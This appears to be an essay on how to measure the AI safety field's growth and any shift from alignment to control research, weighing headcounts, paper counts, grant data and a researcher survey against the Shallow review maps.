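McAleese doesn't seem to have taken his organisations from the Shallow reviews. His 2022 estimate can't have used them, because the first edition came out a year later. For the 2025 list, he says he found organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, and then estimated staff from their websites. He also thanks Ryan Kidd of MATS for data. He didn't copy his staff numbers from the 2024 map either. He gives EleutherAI 5 people where the map has 6, and Timaeus 8 where it has "10+".

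But he had helped compile that map less than a year earlier, so he already knew about small groups such as Simplex and one-person programmes such as Steve Byrnes's. He would have counted an academic group unknown to the map's compilers only if it turned up in his searches. So the lists probably omit some of the same groups, even though the staff estimates are probably separate.

### Counting papers

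Publications can grow at a very different rate from staff. A reply under *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites an older bibliometric study, which found fewer than 20 new Alignment Forum posts and arXiv preprints in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022. That is growth of at least 82 per cent a year, about three times McAleese's rate for researchers. Part of this growth came from the opening of the Alignment Forum in 2018, and the number of forum posts grew much faster than the number of preprints.

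McAleese had a reason to expect the two rates to match. Under Lotka's law, a rule of thumb about how unevenly people publish,

number of authors with X posts = C ÷ Xⁿ,

where C is the number with a single post. On the Alignment Forum he found that n was about 2.3. With 80 people posting once in six months, the formula gives about 16 who post twice and 6 who post three times. Doubling C doubles every one of these groups, so twice as many researchers write twice as many posts.

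This only follows if n stays the same, which needs checking. If researchers start to write faster, perhaps with help from language models, n falls and output grows faster than staff. So even a perfect headcount wouldn't tell us how many of the 500 extra links in the 2025 edition came from growth in the field.

The most careful count of company papers comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if it was on a company's website or its first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. They went through the websites by hand, searched arXiv titles for particular words, and put each paper in the one category that fitted best.

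The final set had 80 papers. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about mechanistic interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. The other 11 were spread over five small categories.

The first version included only 61 papers. The summary on IAPS's website still gives that number, but a bug in the code had wrongly excluded some papers, and fixing it raised the total by 31 per cent. Growth of that size would take more than a year and a half at 15 per cent a year, or well over a year at 20 per cent. The collection may still be incomplete. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, commented on Zach Stein-Perlman's post about the study that one of the project's data files lacked about half of the company's interpretability work. Stein-Perlman, in *IAPS*, called counting papers "crude" because it ignores their quality and sometimes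 leaves out valuable work that isn't a paper.

A much larger bibliometric study followed, *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025). It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. Most of these papers aren't about safety, so growth in the total doesn't show whether the safety field grew. Within the collection, the study defines governance research as technical and applied work on safety and reliability.

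A fixed set of eleven institutions has a major advantage over the maps, because it doesn't grow when someone discovers another institution. But it also excludes every new organisation, and new organisations accounted for much of the growth on McAleese's lists. A study of this kind could find flat output at the eleven institutions even if the field had doubled.

The later study isn't a fully independent check on IAPS either. Strauss and colleagues drew Anthropic and OpenAI papers from the IAPS collection by Delaney and colleagues, then added records from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work. If the IAPS team overlooked an Anthropic paper and OpenAlex didn't have it, both studies lack it. The IAPS period also ends eight months before the later study's, so anyone looking for a recent trend at those two companies should first check how Strauss and colleagues covered those months.

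*The Guardrail* is probably the closest thing to a language-model classification for 2026. Its tags could become a useful time series if their definitions stay fixed.

### Counting money

Grant totals have grown far faster than any of the headcounts. Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. August 2026 alone accounted for $352 million, slightly more than all of 2025.

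The money committed rose by 109 per cent from 2024 to 2025. If staff grew by 20 per cent, the money committed per person rose by about 74 per cent. Researchers may have spent more on computing, and the categories include security and training programmes as well as research. A commitment can also pay for years of work that hasn't happened yet. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an $11 million grant to CHAI in 2021 that was meant to last five years. A chart that puts the whole sum in 2021 shows a spike that year and nothing for the next four, though CHAI may have spent it evenly.

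Adding funders' grants together counts some money twice. About half of the money in the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, came from Open Philanthropy, so the same dollar can appear once when the fund receives it and again when the fund grants it to a researcher.

The unit matters as well. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, lists 226 grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and 234 from Manifund. By number of grants, Manifund was the bigger funder. By money it gave about $6 million, against roughly $400 million. (The second figure is higher than Coefficient Giving's own, probably because the digest includes policy grants.)

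Public grant records also lag behind funding decisions. The LessWrong copy of *AI safety funder bulletin* counts 184 grants for 2025 in Coefficient Giving's main AI fund, but only 46 for 2026 as of about mid-year. Someone relying on that database would have thought giving was slowing in a year when it was on course to nearly triple. The bulletin's compiler also couldn't find the total for grants that the funder doesn't publish. The Long-Term Future Fund has posted no grant updates since early 2024.

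Grant records can confirm that a project existed and received funding, often more reliably than a map can. However, they are a weak check on 20 per cent growth. They suggest that hiring may speed up, at least among organisations that depend on charitable money, but they leave out what companies spend on their own staff.

### From alignment to control

A proper test of the second claim would compare control's share of the work at two dates, under one definition. None of these sources allows that comparison, and only the IAPS study comes close. Delaney and colleagues sorted 31 months of papers from three companies and placed none in their category "Controlling untrusted AIs". They placed 39 per cent in human feedback, much of which is alignment research in the most ordinary sense.

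Company researchers may have been working on a subject even if its category is empty under Delaney and colleagues' rules. Multi-agent safety was also empty, and they explain that this understates the work being done. DeepMind had published *Melting Pot*, a set of tests for how well AI systems cooperate, but the title contained none of their search terms. Other relevant papers had first authors who worked elsewhere. Control papers could easily have been left out for the same reasons. The idea of control came from Redwood Research, a non-profit, so a company researcher who was the third author on a Redwood paper would not have counted.

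Still, unless the search was badly biased against control papers, finding none among 80 means that control was a very small part of what these companies published before August 2024. If control had made up 3.7 per cent of their eligible papers, a random sample of 80 would have contained none only about 5 per cent of the time.

McAleese's 2025 list seems consistent with this, since it puts only 11 of 604 FTEs in the control category, ten at Redwood and one at a start-up called Luthien. But he gives each organisation a single category. He counts all 40 people at Anthropic as interpretability researchers, though Arb Research list a control team there, and a team at Google DeepMind whose work includes control. An organisation can also change its subject completely without changing its headcount. In 2022, when Redwood was still doing interpretability, he estimated that it had 12 researchers. A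 graph made from the 2025 list would nevertheless show ten people working on control since 2021, when Redwood began.

The survey is less useful than it first appears. AE Studio ran it in early 2024 and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers. Respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, followed by training methods and other ways of shaping current models. They were less enthusiastic about having AI do the alignment research, and least enthusiastic about theory.

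The survey's answers are opinions about what is promising, collected once, so they can't show a shift towards any research direction. The directions came from the 2023 Shallow review, which put much ordinary alignment work, such as preventing deception and editing models, in a group called "Control the thing". A reader who matched the answers to that heading could report strong support for control when respondents had been rating something else.

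*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* lists "control" beside safe reinforcement learning and uses it to mean learning under safety constraints. Much of what Redwood means by the word is under "Runtime monitoring" and "Containment & sandboxing". An automated search for "control" in titles would collect many robotics papers and miss papers on monitoring.

The evidence fits a narrower claim than the one in the reviews. Control was a new idea that attracted attention at a non-profit and on the forums in 2023 and 2024, and by 2025 at least two large companies had assigned people to it. There is little sign that researchers as a whole were leaving alignment for control. Alignment still made up most of the companies' published work when the reviews' compilers said the turn to control was continuing.

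### How much agreement is worth

Agreement between several sources is strong evidence of a trend only to the extent that their errors are independent. But most of these sources have some connection with the maps or with each other.

| Source | Who or what is in the sample | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese, 2022 | 21 organisations and 80 people from the Alignment Forum | a forum that the maps also search |
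| McAleese, 2025 | about 70 organisations | its compiler worked on the 2024 map |
| Delaney and colleagues | 80 papers from three companies | none found; they built their categories from other sources |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 papers from eleven institutions | reuses part of the IAPS collection |
| Berg and colleagues | about 125 volunteers | recruited on LessWrong; categories from the 2023 map |
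| Coefficient Giving | its own commitments | paid for the 2025 map and for much of the work in it |

The survey is the measure most closely connected to the maps. AE Studio recruited almost all the respondents through a post on LessWrong, where the Shallow reviews also appear, so academics who never read the site are likely to be missing from both. Berg and colleagues found that respondents predicted very accurately how the rest of the sample would rate each research direction. That might mean that alignment researchers understand their field well, or that people who answer surveys on LessWrong have read the same things. Berg and colleagues warn against using the ratings to argue that people should abandon theory, partly because they asked only about directions within the Shallow review's framework. AE Studio also has a stake in this, since it works on neglected approaches and expects most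 of them to count as theory.

The IAPS study is the most useful one to compare with the maps, because its authors took their categories from older research agendas and chose papers by affiliation. If they repeated it for August 2024 to the end of 2026 with the same rules, and the number of control papers rose from zero to ten or fifteen, that would be good evidence of a change at the companies it covers. It would also make a rise in the Shallow review's control entry over the same period much easier to believe.

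Even if all the sources agreed, they could still be missing the same research. Suppose the three companies hired 300 more safety researchers and told them not to publish. Papers, grants and links would not change, and McAleese would find no new names on the companies' public pages. Delaney and colleagues tried to allow for this by asking which kinds of research a company has commercial or legal reasons to do, whether or not it publishes the results. Their answer is partly guesswork, but it addresses a problem that the mapmakers mostly just acknowledge. They expected model organisms of misalignment (models deliberately built to misbehave), multi-agent safety and safety by design to stay neglected at companies unless someone else paid for them.

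### What only the maps record

The maps are often better than any of these measures at picking up new ideas. Leech listed control as an active agenda in November 2023, when the people working on it were mostly a few staff at one non-profit, Redwood. A study of company papers that covered another eight months found no papers on it, and a grant database would have shown only that Redwood received money.

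The Shallow reviews also cover people without an institution, grant or paper. Someone living on savings and posting results on the Alignment Forum isn't in a collection of papers from eleven institutions. McAleese counted such people among his 80 in 2022, but his 2025 list starts from organisations and includes only a few individuals.

Blog posts also matter because researchers use them to say when they have changed their minds. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a progress update with negative results for sparse autoencoders and announced that it was making that research a lower priority. Arb Research list the update among the company's outputs, but the sparse coding list still grew 2.6-fold in that edition. A bibliometric count might well have risen too, since papers from earlier work keep coming out for months after a team moves on. A single post in which a leading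 team explains why it is stopping can be better evidence of where a subject is heading than that year's paper count.
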